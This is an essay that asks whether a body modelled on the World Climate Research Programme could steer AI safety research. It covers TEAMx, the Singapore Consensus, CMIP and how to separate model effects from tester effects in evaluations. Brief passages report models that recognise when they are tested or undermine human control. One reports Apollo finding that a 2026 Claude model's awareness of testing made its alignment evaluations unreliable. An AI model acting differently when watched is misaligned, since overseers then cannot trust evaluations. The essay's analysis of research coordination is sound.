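# Whether an intergovernmental coordinating programme could steer AI safety research

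## What the World Climate Research Programme does and where AI safety research is done

The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) is an international body that plans and coordinates research on the climate system. It was established in 1980. It has almost no research money of its own, and national funders pay the scientists who take part. AI safety research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause harm and how to prevent it. The field is much younger, and a large share of its work is done inside the private companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

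Climate research is an obvious model to consider for organising AI safety research across borders, because scientists in many countries have cooperated on it for more than four decades without a common employer or budget. Whether the same arrangement could steer AI safety research depends on how the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) gets research done without paying for it, and on who would have to cooperate in AI safety.

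### Sponsors, committee and projects

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, founded the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) with the International Council for Science, a non-governmental federation of academies and scientific unions that became the International Science Council in 2018. UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission became the third sponsor in 1993, so two of the three sponsors are intergovernmental. *Review of the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP)* (Slingo, New and colleagues, 2018) lists two founding aims, which were to find out how far climate is predictable and how far humans influence it. These are research aims that do not commit any government to a policy.

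The sponsors choose a Joint Scientific Committee of up to 18 volunteer scientists. WCRP says they do this by mutual agreement. Under WCRP's rules, members serve for four years and may serve two more. The committee elects its own chair, who answers to the sponsors for everything the programme does. In 2026 it has 16 members from 14 countries, including China, India, Kenya, Brazil and the United States, according to WCRP's *Joint Scientific Committee (JSC) 2026*. WMO hosts a small secretariat in Geneva that supports the committee. Slingo and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the secretariat's director reports to the committee's chair on science and to WMO's secretary-general on money and administration.

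Most of the scientific activity happens at lower levels of the programme. The record of the committee's April session (WCRP, 2026) covers six core projects, which are long-lived communities of researchers working on the oceans, the ice, the atmosphere, the water and energy cycle, modelling, and regional information. WCRP also runs six "Lighthouse Activities", which are meant to be quicker and to take up emerging topics, and two flagship activities. The better known flagship is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which climate centres run the same experiments on their own models and publish the output. Each core project has its own steering group, project office, and panels or working groups. The water and energy project, GEWEX, has four panels that oversee about 40 active projects.

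The committee's formal powers look modest. All nine decisions in the April 2026 record concern memberships, WCRP's own budget or a planning workshop. The committee approved nominees for several steering groups but held back two of GEWEX's nominees because it wanted more scientists from the Global South. It did not tell any laboratory what to study, and it has no means of doing so.

### From a proposal to a field campaign

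TEAMx, a project on the atmosphere over mountains, is a fair example of how an activity gets from a scientist's proposal to funded work. Weather and climate models still calculate much of the exchange of heat, moisture and air over mountains with formulas derived for flat ground. *The TEAMx Observational Campaign* (Lehner, Acquistapace and colleagues, 2026) explains that many of these formulas fail in complex terrain, but modellers keep using them because they lack better ones. Observations detailed enough to develop replacements are rare, and collecting them takes many instruments in the same valleys at the same time.

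TEAMx began in 2017, when a number of researchers called for a joint international effort and drew up a memorandum of understanding (GEWEX, 2026). More than 40 institutions have since signed it. WCRP became involved in 2019, when the GEWEX panel on regional water and climate reviewed the group's work and accepted TEAMx as one of its projects. The group already had the memorandum, review papers, a workshop, and a plan for a field campaign in the Alps in 2023 (GEWEX, 2019).

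Acceptance brought no research grant, so each group had to find its own money, usually from a national or European funder. For example, in UKRI's *TEAMxUK*, a call for proposals that closed in June 2024, the Natural Environment Research Council offered to pay 80% of the cost of up to four projects, each costing up to £587,500. The winners would form the British contribution to TEAMx. But the council required every project to serve a national purpose by producing something that weather and climate models could use, specifically the new forecasting system of the Met Office, the British weather service. TEAMx's partners in Innsbruck and Karlsruhe could discuss ideas with applicants but could not advise them on the design of a bid.

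Funders in other countries made their own decisions. Arias and Nazemi (2024), in *2024 GEWEX Hydroclimatology Panel (GHP) Meeting*, report that TEAMx had gained 11 newly funded projects within a few months. According to Lehner and colleagues, total funding had reached about 20 million euros by 2026. Their acknowledgements list funders in eight countries and the European Research Council. The partner institutions jointly paid for a part-time coordination office. Measurements began in September 2024, a year later than the 2019 plan had scheduled, and lasted a year. They used about 30 sites in a strip across the Alps and up to three research aircraft.

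Some of the 20 million euros would surely have come without WCRP, since TEAMx had organised itself before the panel accepted it and WMO's weather research programme had already endorsed it in 2018. The panel contributed a recognised name, a yearly review by outside scientists, and contact with related projects. GEWEX's *New Regional Hydroclimate Project (RHP) Approval/Assessment Criteria* (2013) sets similar terms for a related type of project, which must make its conclusions and tools openly available while GEWEX provides a forum for collaboration. It probably helps scientists to be able to show a funder that an international panel has looked at their plan and found it worth doing, but nobody can tell from the totals how much.

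The panel's other projects vary in funding and organisation. Arias and Nazemi contrast Baltic Earth, which has no core funding and relies on the pooled efforts of individual researchers, with Global Water Futures in Canada, which had a large central budget and a top-down organisation. Both had the same GEWEX status. The idea for a project does not always come from scientists. The Global Precipitation Experiment, one of the Lighthouse Activities, began in 2020 as a discussion among United States government agencies, which were potential funders. The agencies took the idea to WCRP in 2021, and the Joint Scientific Committee approved a planning team in May 2022 (WCRP 2023).

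### Neighbouring kinds of institution

WCRP is a coordinating programme, a standing international body that organises joint research which others do and fund. It is easy to confuse with four other kinds of institution that also appear in proposals for AI.

- An assessment panel, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), summarises existing research for governments and does none of its own.
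- A joint laboratory, such as the particle-physics centre CERN, runs shared equipment with its own staff on behalf of its member states.
- A funder, such as the Natural Environment Research Council, chooses among proposals and pays for the ones it likes.
- A regulator applies binding rules to companies or individuals and can penalise those who break them.

Outsiders are most likely to confuse the IPCC with WCRP, because the IPCC depends on work that WCRP organises. Slingo and colleagues say that successive IPCC reports have relied on the CMIP archive. This division of labour matters for AI because a panel that summarises the literature can only report experiments that somebody has already run.

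### What AI safety research covers and who does it

Most technical AI safety research is on evaluations, alignment, interpretability or safeguards. An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it deceives its users under pressure. Alignment research tries to make models pursue the aims that their developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody foresaw in training. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to explain why it produces a given output. Safeguards are the protections around a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring that catches misbehaviour, and limits on who may use which capability.

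In practice, a single experiment may belong to two or three of these kinds of research. They differ more clearly in what a researcher needs. Many evaluations require only sending a model questions or tasks and reading its replies. Most interpretability work requires the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. A study of how a bad tendency arises may require repeated training runs, which cost far more than an academic group can usually afford.

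Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are therefore at the centre of the field. They own the leading models and have the computing power, and unless they release a model's weights, they decide which outsiders may examine it and how closely. Only a small share of their staff works on safety. In March, Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), written for Bloomberg, gave a rough estimate of about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%, as relayed in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. OpenAI had around 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves roughly 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

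These numbers are rough. Mentat objects that the count has no clear definition of safety work, and a full-time count misses anyone who spends half the week training a model and the other half testing it for misuse. The count also excludes people outside the four companies. Still, the order of magnitude is informative. Lehner and colleagues list more than 120 authors and team members for one campaign on mountain weather. Most of them presumably had other duties at the time, but the comparison suggests that an international programme for AI safety would have few specialists to coordinate, and that many of them would work for the same few employers.

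Outside the companies, governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks. Britain's is called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Several of these institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Universities as far apart as Berkeley and Peking University have research groups, typically made up of a professor and a few doctoral students. The rest of the research is done by non-profit organisations such as METR, which specialises in evaluations, and Redwood Research, which specialises in methods for keeping a model under control even if its aims turn out to be bad. Most academic and non-profit teams have tens of members at most.

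Weather services, universities and public research institutes carried out the TEAMx campaign, nearly all of them with public money, and they could join by signing a memorandum. Public bodies and universities working on AI safety could sign a similar document, but they would still lack access to the AI companies' most advanced models, which they most want to study.

### Three meanings of steering

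"Steering" research can mean three things, and arguments about AI often shift between them. A programme can change what researchers measure and how, or which problems they work on. Changing where money and staff go is harder.

TEAMx did these things to very different degrees. It clearly influenced what was measured. The partners agreed on sites and on two six-week periods of intensive observation, during which the scientists in the field met every day to decide what to measure next. Some evidence suggests that TEAMx also influenced which questions were studied. The three themes of the British call (air close to the mountain surface, mountain waves, and storm clouds that form over high ground) closely match the international project's own topics. However, British institutions had helped to plan TEAMx, so the influence may have run in both directions. The funders kept control of resources,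 and although TEAMx could give them a reason to spend, each could decline.

In AI safety too, success in one kind of steering is weak evidence of success in another. An international body might persuade every company to report results on a common test without moving any researchers to neglected problems. It might also publish a widely praised list of urgent questions and find that no one funds work on them.

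Four conditions might defeat the analogy with climate research altogether:

- Private ownership. The TEAMx scientists studied an atmosphere that belongs to no one, whereas frontier models belong to companies that compete with one another and can refuse access.
- Speed. Seven years passed between the first call for TEAMx and the first measurements of its main campaign, and AI companies bring out new frontier models every few months.
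- Security. The TEAMx partners planned to put all their campaign data in public repositories within a year, while some results in AI safety, such as a working method for getting round a safeguard, would help an attacker as much as a defender.
- Weak sponsorship. WCRP has had WMO behind it from the beginning, and AI safety research has no international sponsor of comparable standing and only thin support from governments acting together.

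## Setting research priorities without money or authority

Slingo and colleagues, who reviewed WCRP for its sponsors in 2017, wrote that the programme "cannot dictate what work is done" by the scientists who take part, and they thought this should not change. But they also heard that national funding agencies use its advice when deciding what to fund, which gives the Joint Scientific Committee some influence over research.

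### Influence without grants

The easiest way to influence research priorities is to name a problem in public. In April 2026 a co-chair of GEWEX told the committee that satellite missions measuring radiation and rainfall needed to continue without a gap, and according to WCRP, a letter on the subject had gone to the agencies concerned. The "Grand Challenges" were more ambitious. More than 1,900 people attended a WCRP conference in 2011, and the committee drew on their suggestions to announce six topics it considered urgent, such as melting ice and the role of clouds in warming. Younger researchers in particular took an interest, according to Slingo and colleagues.

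The committee and its projects also bring people together to plan work too large for one country. The Global Precipitation Experiment plans to coordinate field campaigns, observations and modelling across different regions during its "Years of Precipitation", 2028 to 2030. One of its working groups will approach funding agencies as well as scientists about possible projects. Fixing the dates early helps because a national group can tell its funder when the money is needed and what would be lost if it came late.

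WCRP's name also helps a grant application. A funder usually has more good proposals than money, and its officials may know little about a specialised subject such as mountain weather. If an international panel has accepted the plan, they can assume that specialists elsewhere have read it and that other countries mean to contribute. The expected contributions make the project look like good value. The British funder of TEAMx, for example, committed at most £1.88 million, and the scientists it funds joined a far larger campaign. Slingo and colleagues call this effect "gearing". They report that some funding agencies know the core projects by name, and warn that scientists might lose grants if WCRP reorganised those projects carelessly.

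The name helps some activities more than others. A funding agency can easily see why it should pay for a global rainfall dataset, and NASA has supported GEWEX for years. Slingo and colleagues found it much less obvious how an agency would pay for a Grand Challenge.

WCRP's name also doesn't help with funders who have never heard of it. An earlier review panel, appointed by the sponsors and a group of funding agencies, reported in 2009 that WCRP was in many cases little known at national level. This had recently made it harder for some scientists to get funding for work connected with WCRP. When funders do value an endorsement, the endorsing body can attach conditions to it. For example, the Global Precipitation Experiment intends to require data sharing from any project it endorses.

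Neither review panel compared the success of grant applications with and without WCRP's backing, so the evidence that this backing helps comes from what funders and scientists said about it.

### What would have happened anyway

Slingo and colleagues named achievements they judged impossible without the cooperation WCRP arranged: the World Ocean Circulation Experiment, a survey of the world's oceans; TOGA-COARE, an intensive field campaign in the western Pacific; GEWEX's global datasets; and the CMIP archive. TOGA-COARE belonged to a larger WCRP programme on the tropical oceans and the atmosphere, which the 2009 panel credits with making practical predictions of El Niño possible. The panel also says that the programme's measuring techniques later became part of the permanent ocean observing system.

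These are impressive examples, but a review of this kind cannot prove that they depended on WCRP. The sponsors chose the panel. WCRP's director, projects and working groups supplied written assessments of their own performance, and the panel chose its interviewees partly for their dealings with the programme. This presumably made it hard to find people who had tried to work with WCRP and given up. The panel also set out to find successes, and it did not examine similar campaigns that had managed without WCRP. It had no agreed measure of success, and one of its suggestions was that WCRP consider how to measure it.

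The panel reported low morale on the committee, confusion about the director's job, and sponsors who seldom discussed the programme with each other, so its praise for the science is unlikely to be flattery. However, both the praise and the criticism of the management supported the panel's recommendations for a new governing board and more money from the sponsors.

The 2009 panel asked what scientists, sponsors and users gained from WCRP that they would not have gained without it, and raised the possibility that the programme had outlived its purpose. Its questionnaire received only 23 replies, but the panel also had a consultant's earlier interviews with 85 people. It concluded that WCRP's greatest value was in bringing together scientists from different countries and helping them set joint objectives.

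That conclusion is plausible, because a survey of every ocean requires ships and instruments from many countries, and somebody has to decide who goes where. The two reviews make a strong case that climate science needed an international planner, but their case that it needed this particular one is weaker. The sponsors or a few large national agencies could perhaps have organised some of the work themselves, as the founders of TEAMx did on a smaller scale.

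### Choosing between projects

WCRP has been much less successful at deciding what matters most. The 2009 panel asked it to introduce clear priorities across the whole programme. The panel considered WCRP's strategy for 2005 to 2015 a fine scientific document, but the strategy gave little attention to how to weigh priorities against each other. The panel had seen no evidence that the projects were stopping anything to make room for shared work, and it feared that the strategy would deliver only what the projects were going to deliver anyway. To set priorities, the panel proposed that WCRP concentrate on work needed for the next IPCC report, even if some existing work had to wait.

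When Slingo and colleagues began their review in 2017, the strategy had expired and WCRP had not replaced it. They found that WCRP was struggling to set priorities and to stop less important activities. The committee spent most of its meetings listening to reports. About 70 people attended the latest meeting, so the organisers had to run sessions in parallel. The core projects set their own strategies, and the committee had little success in making them fit together. The panel thought the projects seemed content to follow their traditional agendas, and it could not tell whether they had noticed that society's needs had changed.

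However, the same panel saw evidence that the core projects regularly reviewed their activities, closed the ones they had finished and chose new ones. Scientists within a project could evidently set their own priorities, but nobody chose between projects, and the committee did not have a large enough budget to force a choice.

For example, climate scientists broadly agreed that they needed better models. But when one of WCRP's advisory councils surveyed the programme's activities, it counted 67 modelling projects, and only a small fraction of them were about improving the models. The others used existing models to study something else. The council concluded that model development still lacked the central place it deserved, despite many efforts over the years. Researchers can probably publish sooner by using a model than by rebuilding one, and a committee statement that models need improving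 does not change that.

The Grand Challenges did not solve the problem either. WCRP introduced them after the 2009 review as temporary activities that would cut across the core projects, show progress and then close. The one on clouds did well under energetic leaders, but others struggled. Some scientists in the core projects saw them as a distraction from more fundamental work. In 2017 the committee was still considering when to end the Challenges, and some had important work due to start in 2018 or 2019.

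Slingo and colleagues wanted a more drastic change. They said emphatically that the four core projects were no longer the right ones and suggested replacing them with three broad themes. All four still exist in 2026, one under a new name, alongside two newer projects that have taken in much of the modelling and regional work. WCRP did follow the advice to write a new strategy, which runs through 2028.

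### Closing activities in 2026

The committee's April 2026 session shows why it is so hard to end an activity. My Climate Risk, one of the Lighthouse Activities, studies climate risk from the perspective of local decision-makers through a network of regional hubs. Its members had just held a general assembly and, according to WCRP, were quite disappointed at the prospect of closure because some hubs had only recently joined.

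They had a reasonable case, because the activity had been effective at drawing in scientists from the Global South and people from the social sciences and humanities, and the committee was trying to do the same elsewhere in the programme. Participants in the session suggested that My Climate Risk should write down its lessons and that a core project might host it when it eventually closed, but they left the matter for further discussion.

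The leaders of Safe Landing Climates, which studies dangerous climate changes and ways to avoid them, were looking for new ideas and were open to closing it in 2027 if they found none. CLIVAR, the ocean project, reported difficulty starting new work without ending old work. The committee did not close any activities but passed the question to a task team, which is to assess all the core projects and Lighthouse Activities for achievements, gaps and overlaps.

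A funder can end a project by letting a grant run out. WCRP can only withdraw its name and a little support. Doing so saves little, since most of the money was never WCRP's, and it causes resentment among volunteers whom WCRP needs for other work. This makes it easier to add a priority than to remove one. At the same session, participants discussed a draft paper on research directions after 2028, which already covered water, ice, the carbon cycle, extreme events, artificial intelligence and regional information, among other subjects. They worried that atmospheric science was missing and asked for more about the biosphere. The International Science Council, one of the sponsors, pointed out two more gaps.

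### The Singapore Consensus

AI safety researchers already have an international list of priorities, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, May 2025). Officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency that helped produce the list, explain in *Strengthening global AI safety* that the main aim was a practical, shared research agenda.

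A committee of eight academics from the United States, Canada, China and Singapore wrote the first draft. Its members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Dawn Song and Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Lan Xue of Tsinghua University. The committee started from the *International AI Safety Report*, a summary of the evidence chaired by Bengio and backed by 33 governments, and added proposals from at least a dozen existing research agendas and similar documents. Before a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, it sent the draft to everyone who planned to attend. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several government AI safety institutes. The committee revised the draft several times in response to comments and published it within two weeks of the meeting. All the contributors spoke for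 themselves, so the document does not bind any company or government.

Song and colleagues divide technical research into three areas, listed here in no order of importance. Risk assessment covers methods for finding out what a model can do and how much harm it might cause, including ways for outsiders to test a model without being able to steal it. Development involves building a trustworthy system by specifying how it should behave, designing it accordingly, and verifying that it meets the specification. Control begins after release and includes monitoring a system, intervening when it misbehaves, and preparing society for its effects.

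Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) kept the three areas and made societal resilience a fourth, because growing numbers of incidents had convinced them that prevention alone was not enough. The steering committee now included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and contributors came from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei as well as the large American companies.

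The new edition is more pointed than the first. It singles out three problems that the previous year had made more pressing:

- the rapid growth of misuse, especially in cyberattacks and sexual imagery;
- the safety of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter;
- models that recognise when somebody is testing them or that can undermine human control.

It also sorts the research into seven areas of public policy, from biological weapons to mental health, and names the most urgent directions in each. With seven areas to choose from, a funder could still justify almost any safety project.

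Bengio and colleagues hope that their work will inform research funding. In their summary and introduction, they name no grant, project or change of staff that resulted from the 2025 edition, and its effect on funding and research is still unknown. The two editions came out fourteen months apart, which left funders little time to draw up a call and choose among proposals. Similar wording in a later call would be weak evidence of influence, because the writers took many of their topics from agendas researchers were already following. A funder saying that the document had changed its plans would be stronger evidence, as would people moving to a problem they had neglected. The 2009 panel's worry about WCRP applies here too, since an agenda may describe what researchers were going to do anyway.

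Like WCRP, the Singapore meetings identify problems and bring people together, but they do not endorse individual projects. A university researcher can quote the document in a grant application, but cannot get anything like the acceptance that the GEWEX panel gave TEAMx. Endorsement would be fairly easy to add, and it could help academic and non-profit groups get grants from the government funds that now pay for alignment research.

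### Researchers who need no grants

Endorsement would mean much less to safety researchers at the large AI companies. Their employers pay them, supply their computing power and decide what they work on. A company that is about to release a model will put its own tests ahead of a list of research priorities from Singapore.

So far the influence seems to have run largely from the companies to the list. Song and colleagues used research agendas from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for their first draft. Bengio and colleagues cite recommendations for research directions that Anthropic published in 2025. If company teams now work on topics in the Consensus, they may be continuing with their own plans.

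Company researchers might still respond, because they care what other specialists think of them and many came from universities. They also face problems that one company cannot solve alone. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, for example, every developer that uses similar tests has reason to worry. Bengio and colleagues argue that rivals can cooperate on research that gives little competitive advantage, including certain methods of risk evaluation and verification. They compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information.

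The comparison with aircraft makers is fair for research of that kind, but less so where cooperation has drawbacks for the company. Letting outsiders examine an unreleased model, for example, takes staff time and may expose secrets. Bengio and colleagues do not expect better research to be enough. They say existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability before they will adopt the best practices.

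Climate modellers are also paid by their employers, and they join CMIP without a WCRP grant because the results reach the IPCC and other centres take part. A list of topics offers no similar incentive. It would probably affect company researchers mostly through other people: a regulator who asks about a topic on the list, an outside tester who develops a better method, or a doctoral student who chooses a subject from it and later joins a company. All these routes are slow or depend on somebody with more power than the people who wrote the list.

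### Whether the field agrees enough to rank its problems

Tegmark told Euronews (2025) that the AI summit in Paris earlier that year had left a false impression that people disagree about AI safety. The Singapore documents offer some support for his view. Employees of competing companies and researchers from the United States and China contributed to both editions, and the main structure stayed the same from one year to the next. Bengio and colleagues also report that experts largely agree on research priorities.

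However, the organisers designed the process to find points of broad consensus, and people can agree more easily that a topic belongs on a list than on where it should rank, because nobody loses anything when a list gets longer. Song and colleagues also acknowledged that researchers use different definitions and classifications, and did not claim that the ones they chose were better.

The contributors disagree about policy as well as terminology. One contributor in 2025 came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligent AI because it believes nobody knows how to make such a system safe. Other contributors work for companies that are building increasingly capable models. All of them can support research into better tests. The Consensus excludes research on AI policy, so it does not cover the question they disagree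 about most.

Suppose a funder can pay for 50 more researchers. If it expects most of the harm to come from criminals who misuse AI, it might assign the researchers to safeguards for open-weight models. If it is more afraid of a model escaping human control, it might prefer alignment or oversight methods. If it cares most about harm happening now, it could reasonably choose mental health or the abuse of children's images. The choice depends on forecasts that nobody can yet check, and on how much weight the funder gives to an unlikely catastrophe compared with a familiar harm.

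Specialists who fear the same thing may still differ on what would help. Bengio and colleagues describe tests by Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluation group, on a 2026 version of Anthropic's model Claude. The model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. One researcher could reasonably take this as a reason to spend much more on evaluations, while another could just as reasonably decide that evaluations are a poor investment and that the money should go to interpretability or to control methods that work even if the model is deceiving its developers.

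Disagreement is therefore a serious obstacle to ranking, but WCRP's experience suggests that agreement would not remove the difficulty. Climate scientists have shared two founding aims since 1980, yet their committee still cannot easily say which activity should stop. Even an agreed ranking would have little practical effect until somebody used it to divide a budget.

A coordinating programme could begin with an easier task and point out problems that most specialists consider important but few people study. It could also say where more research is not the main need. Bengio and colleagues do this for sexual images of children and other image-based abuse. They consider the science comparatively mature and think the main constraint is standards and adoption, which could give a funder reason to spend its research money elsewhere. A committee would need some courage to make such judgements, but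 its members would not have to agree on whether criminals or runaway models are the greater danger.

### One agenda and unusual ideas

Even a list without a ranking might do harm if funders relied on it too much. Reviewers with little time could treat it as a checklist, and applicants would soon learn to describe their work in its terms. An international list of priorities from the 1990s or 2000s would probably have put neural networks near the bottom, because they were unfashionable among AI researchers for much of that period, yet all current frontier models are based on them.

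The way Song and colleagues prepared the first Consensus adds to this worry. They began with existing agendas, so an idea missing from all of them could enter only through the comments. The 2026 edition does recommend one unconventional approach, research on AI systems that do not act as agents and could serve as safer guardrails for those that do. The best-known advocate of this approach, Bengio, sits on the steering committee. This suggests that the list has room for a minority approach, though perhaps not for one with less eminent supporters.

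However, a body without money cannot withdraw funding from research that its priorities leave out. The opposite problem was more evident in the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), where old projects continued despite new priorities. AI safety research is already concentrated in a few companies, each with its own agenda, and a list to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contribute could well be broader than any of those agendas. The risk of crowding out other research seems small as long as several funders decide separately, but it would grow if one large fund used the list to decide its grants. Researchers had already planned TEAMx themselves before it came to WCRP, and an AI safety programme could likewise accept proposals on subjects that its published list does not mention.

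## Running the same tests on different models

The climate centres in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) all run the same experiments, which gives them less freedom in how they study a problem than a list of priorities would. WCRP began the first phase in 1995, and the seventh, CMIP7, is now under way. AI safety research has nothing on this scale, although government institutes have run three smaller joint exercises.

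### How CMIP works

*An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) sets out the design of the current phase. To take part, a centre must run a small set of experiments called the DECK (Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima). The set starts with a control run, in which greenhouse gases, land use and other human influences stay at their 1850 levels. This shows how much the simulated climate drifts or fluctuates when no outside influence changes.

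The centre then starts other runs from the control run. In one, carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year. In another, it quadruples at once, and CMIP7 recommends continuing this run for 300 years to see how far the climate warms before it settles. A historical run ends in 2021. A further run simulates only the atmosphere, with sea temperatures set to observed values. CMIP7 now also requires three atmosphere-only runs that measure how strongly a change in the air's composition disturbs a model's energy balance.

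All centres use the same input data, which climate scientists call forcings. For the historical run, these include records of volcanic eruptions, the sun's output, emissions and land use. If two centres used different volcanic records, the difference in data could make one model's results cooler than the other's. The rules still let centres tune and prepare their models in their own ways before the control run, and a model may either take carbon dioxide concentrations as an input or calculate them from emissions.

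CMIP also specifies which data the centres should save. The list starts from 132 widely useful variables, including temperature and rainfall. Groups totalling 106 authors from 25 countries then merged in further requests from scientists and the public. Each centre must also fill in a standard description of its model. A drought specialist can therefore compare dozens of models without contacting the people who built them.

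Everything beyond the DECK is optional. CMIP7 recommends an "Assessment Fast Track" of experiments likely to be useful to the IPCC and to people planning for climate change. Some of these simulate the past with only greenhouse gases, only aerosols or only natural influences, to find out which changes each one caused. Others simulate the future under six emissions paths. Dunne and colleagues want centres to run the highest path and one of the lowest first, so that a centre with little computer time still helps cover the whole range.

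The centres publish their output in a free shared archive, and researchers without a supercomputer do much of the analysis. Dunne and colleagues acknowledge that this is a little unfair, since the modelling centres bear most of the cost while the analysts get the credit for the papers. They advise organisers of such comparisons to invite the people who supply data to be co-authors.

### What one model cannot show

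Comparing models shows how much a result depends on how each model was built. For example, climate models differ in their climate sensitivity, which is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. In the previous phase, CMIP6, the model CESM2 had one of the highest sensitivities, at 5.2°C, and NorESM2-LM had one of the lowest, at 2.5°C, although their atmospheric components are very similar. A scientist with only one of these models could have run it many times without suspecting that a similar model would give about half or twice the warming.

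Repeated runs of one model show how much its results vary by chance. A centre starts the model from slightly different conditions each time, and fluctuations in the weather and the oceans make the results differ. Scientists need to know the size of this spread before they can say that two models really differ.

Agreement between climate models is informative too, but it can mislead. Many models share code or descend from a common ancestor, so ten models that agree may provide much less evidence than ten independent ones would. Models can also share an error. The western tropical Pacific has warmed more than the models simulate on average, and the east has cooled slightly, whereas the models tend to show it warming. Scientists could discover this only by comparing the models with ocean measurements.

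Comparing AI models could be useful in similar ways. If one company's models often lied to users in a certain test and other companies' models rarely did, researchers would look for the cause in that company's training methods. If all the models lied equally often, researchers would suspect something that the companies' methods have in common, or a fault in the test.

### Steering by accident

In their 2018 review of WCRP, Slingo and colleagues called CMIP one of the programme's great success stories, but they also heard evidence that other work had suffered because CMIP took priority. The working group in charge of CMIP concentrated on long-term climate change because the IPCC needed the results. Seasonal forecasting, which also relies on models that couple the ocean to the atmosphere, may have done less well, and the development of better models may have suffered most.

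This is testimony rather than measurement, and modellers had other reasons to neglect development. Still, the damage is plausible, because people who spend a year preparing simulations for a deadline cannot spend that time improving how the model represents clouds. CMIP6 endorsed 22 comparison projects, each with its own requests for experiments and data. According to Dunne and colleagues, the centres were eager to finish everything in time for the next IPCC report, and came to see the combined requests as a single demand.

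WCRP's committee had struggled to redirect researchers through its Grand Challenges. CMIP seems to have changed how modelling centres used their staff, although nobody had decided that it should. Unlike a list of priorities, a common test gives people a deadline and a visible result.

A compulsory set of AI safety tests might have an even stronger effect, because a company can train its models to do well on them. If the set covered cyberattacks but not the slow manipulation of lonely users, safety teams would have a reason to work on cyberattacks even if manipulation did more harm. CMIP7 dealt with a similar problem by keeping the compulsory part small and letting other comparisons run on their own schedules. Organisers of AI tests could do the same, and also regularly change part of the compulsory set.

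### Separating the model from the tester

CMIP is a model intercomparison, a study in which several models go through one common experiment. In an inter-laboratory test, several testers measure the same model to find out how far the result depends on the tester. The difference is easier to see if one writes each test result as a sum:

result = overall mean + model effect + tester effect + noise

The overall mean is the average result across all models and testers. The model effect is how far one model's results lie above or below that average, whoever tests it. The tester effect is how far one tester's results lie above or below the average, whichever model they test. It includes everything the tester does differently, from the wording of the questions to the strictness of the grading. Noise is the remaining variation, such as the chance difference between two runs of the same test.

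The failure rates in this table are invented. They represent the percentage of dangerous requests that a model fulfils, as measured by each tester.

| | Tester 1 | Tester 2 | Tester 3 | Average for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 22 | 13 | 7 | 14 |
| Model B | 26 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| Model C | 33 | 27 | 18 | 26 |
| Average for the tester | 27 | 20 | 13 | 20 |

With all nine results, we can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the tester. Model C's failure rate is 6 points above the overall mean of 20, and Tester 3's results average 7 points below it. Adding these effects gives an expected result of 20 + 6 − 7 = 19 when Tester 3 tests Model C. The result in the table is 18, so the remaining −1 is noise.

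Now suppose that only Tester 2 tests the models. The results are 13, 20 and 27, which put the models in the right order with roughly the right gaps between them. This is a model intercomparison, and it works if people only want to know which model is safer. But they cannot tell whether Tester 2 is strict or lenient, so they do not know how far to trust the figures themselves.

If all three testers examine only Model A, they get 22, 13 and 7. This inter-laboratory test shows that the testers' results differ by up to 15 points on the same model, but it doesn't measure Models B and C.

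Having each company test its own model is the easiest arrangement and the worst. Suppose Tester 1 works for the maker of Model A, Tester 2 for the maker of B and Tester 3 for the maker of C. The companies then publish failure rates of 22, 20 and 18. Model C is the most dangerous but looks the safest because Tester 3 is the most lenient. No statistical method can correct for this, because each tester has measured only its own company's model.

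CMIP has the same weakness in principle, since each centre runs its own model. The common inputs reduce the problem because they leave each centre fewer choices. The centres also publish physical quantities, which helps because anyone can apply the same analysis to them. An AI model's answer to a dangerous request, however, is text, and somebody has to judge whether it is acceptable.

Running all nine tests is expensive, but five would be nearly as good here. Each company could test its own model, and all three could also test Model A. Tester 2 would then find Model B 7 points worse than Model A, and Tester 3 would find Model C 11 points worse, compared with 6 and 12 in the full table. An older open-weight model could serve as the one all three test, since every company can download it and none would have to show its newest model to a rival.

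This shortcut assumes that each tester is equally strict with every model. If a tester's way of asking questions suits one model but confuses another, the sum needs an extra term for that pair of tester and model, and testers must repeat each test to distinguish the extra term from noise. A mistake that all the testers make raises or lowers the overall mean, and comparing their results will not expose it, even with a full table.

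### The institutes' first joint exercise

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, ran its first joint exercise in October and November 2024. In this inter-laboratory test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They knew that two of their three tests were probably too easy to reveal much about the model, but they wanted to practise testing together.

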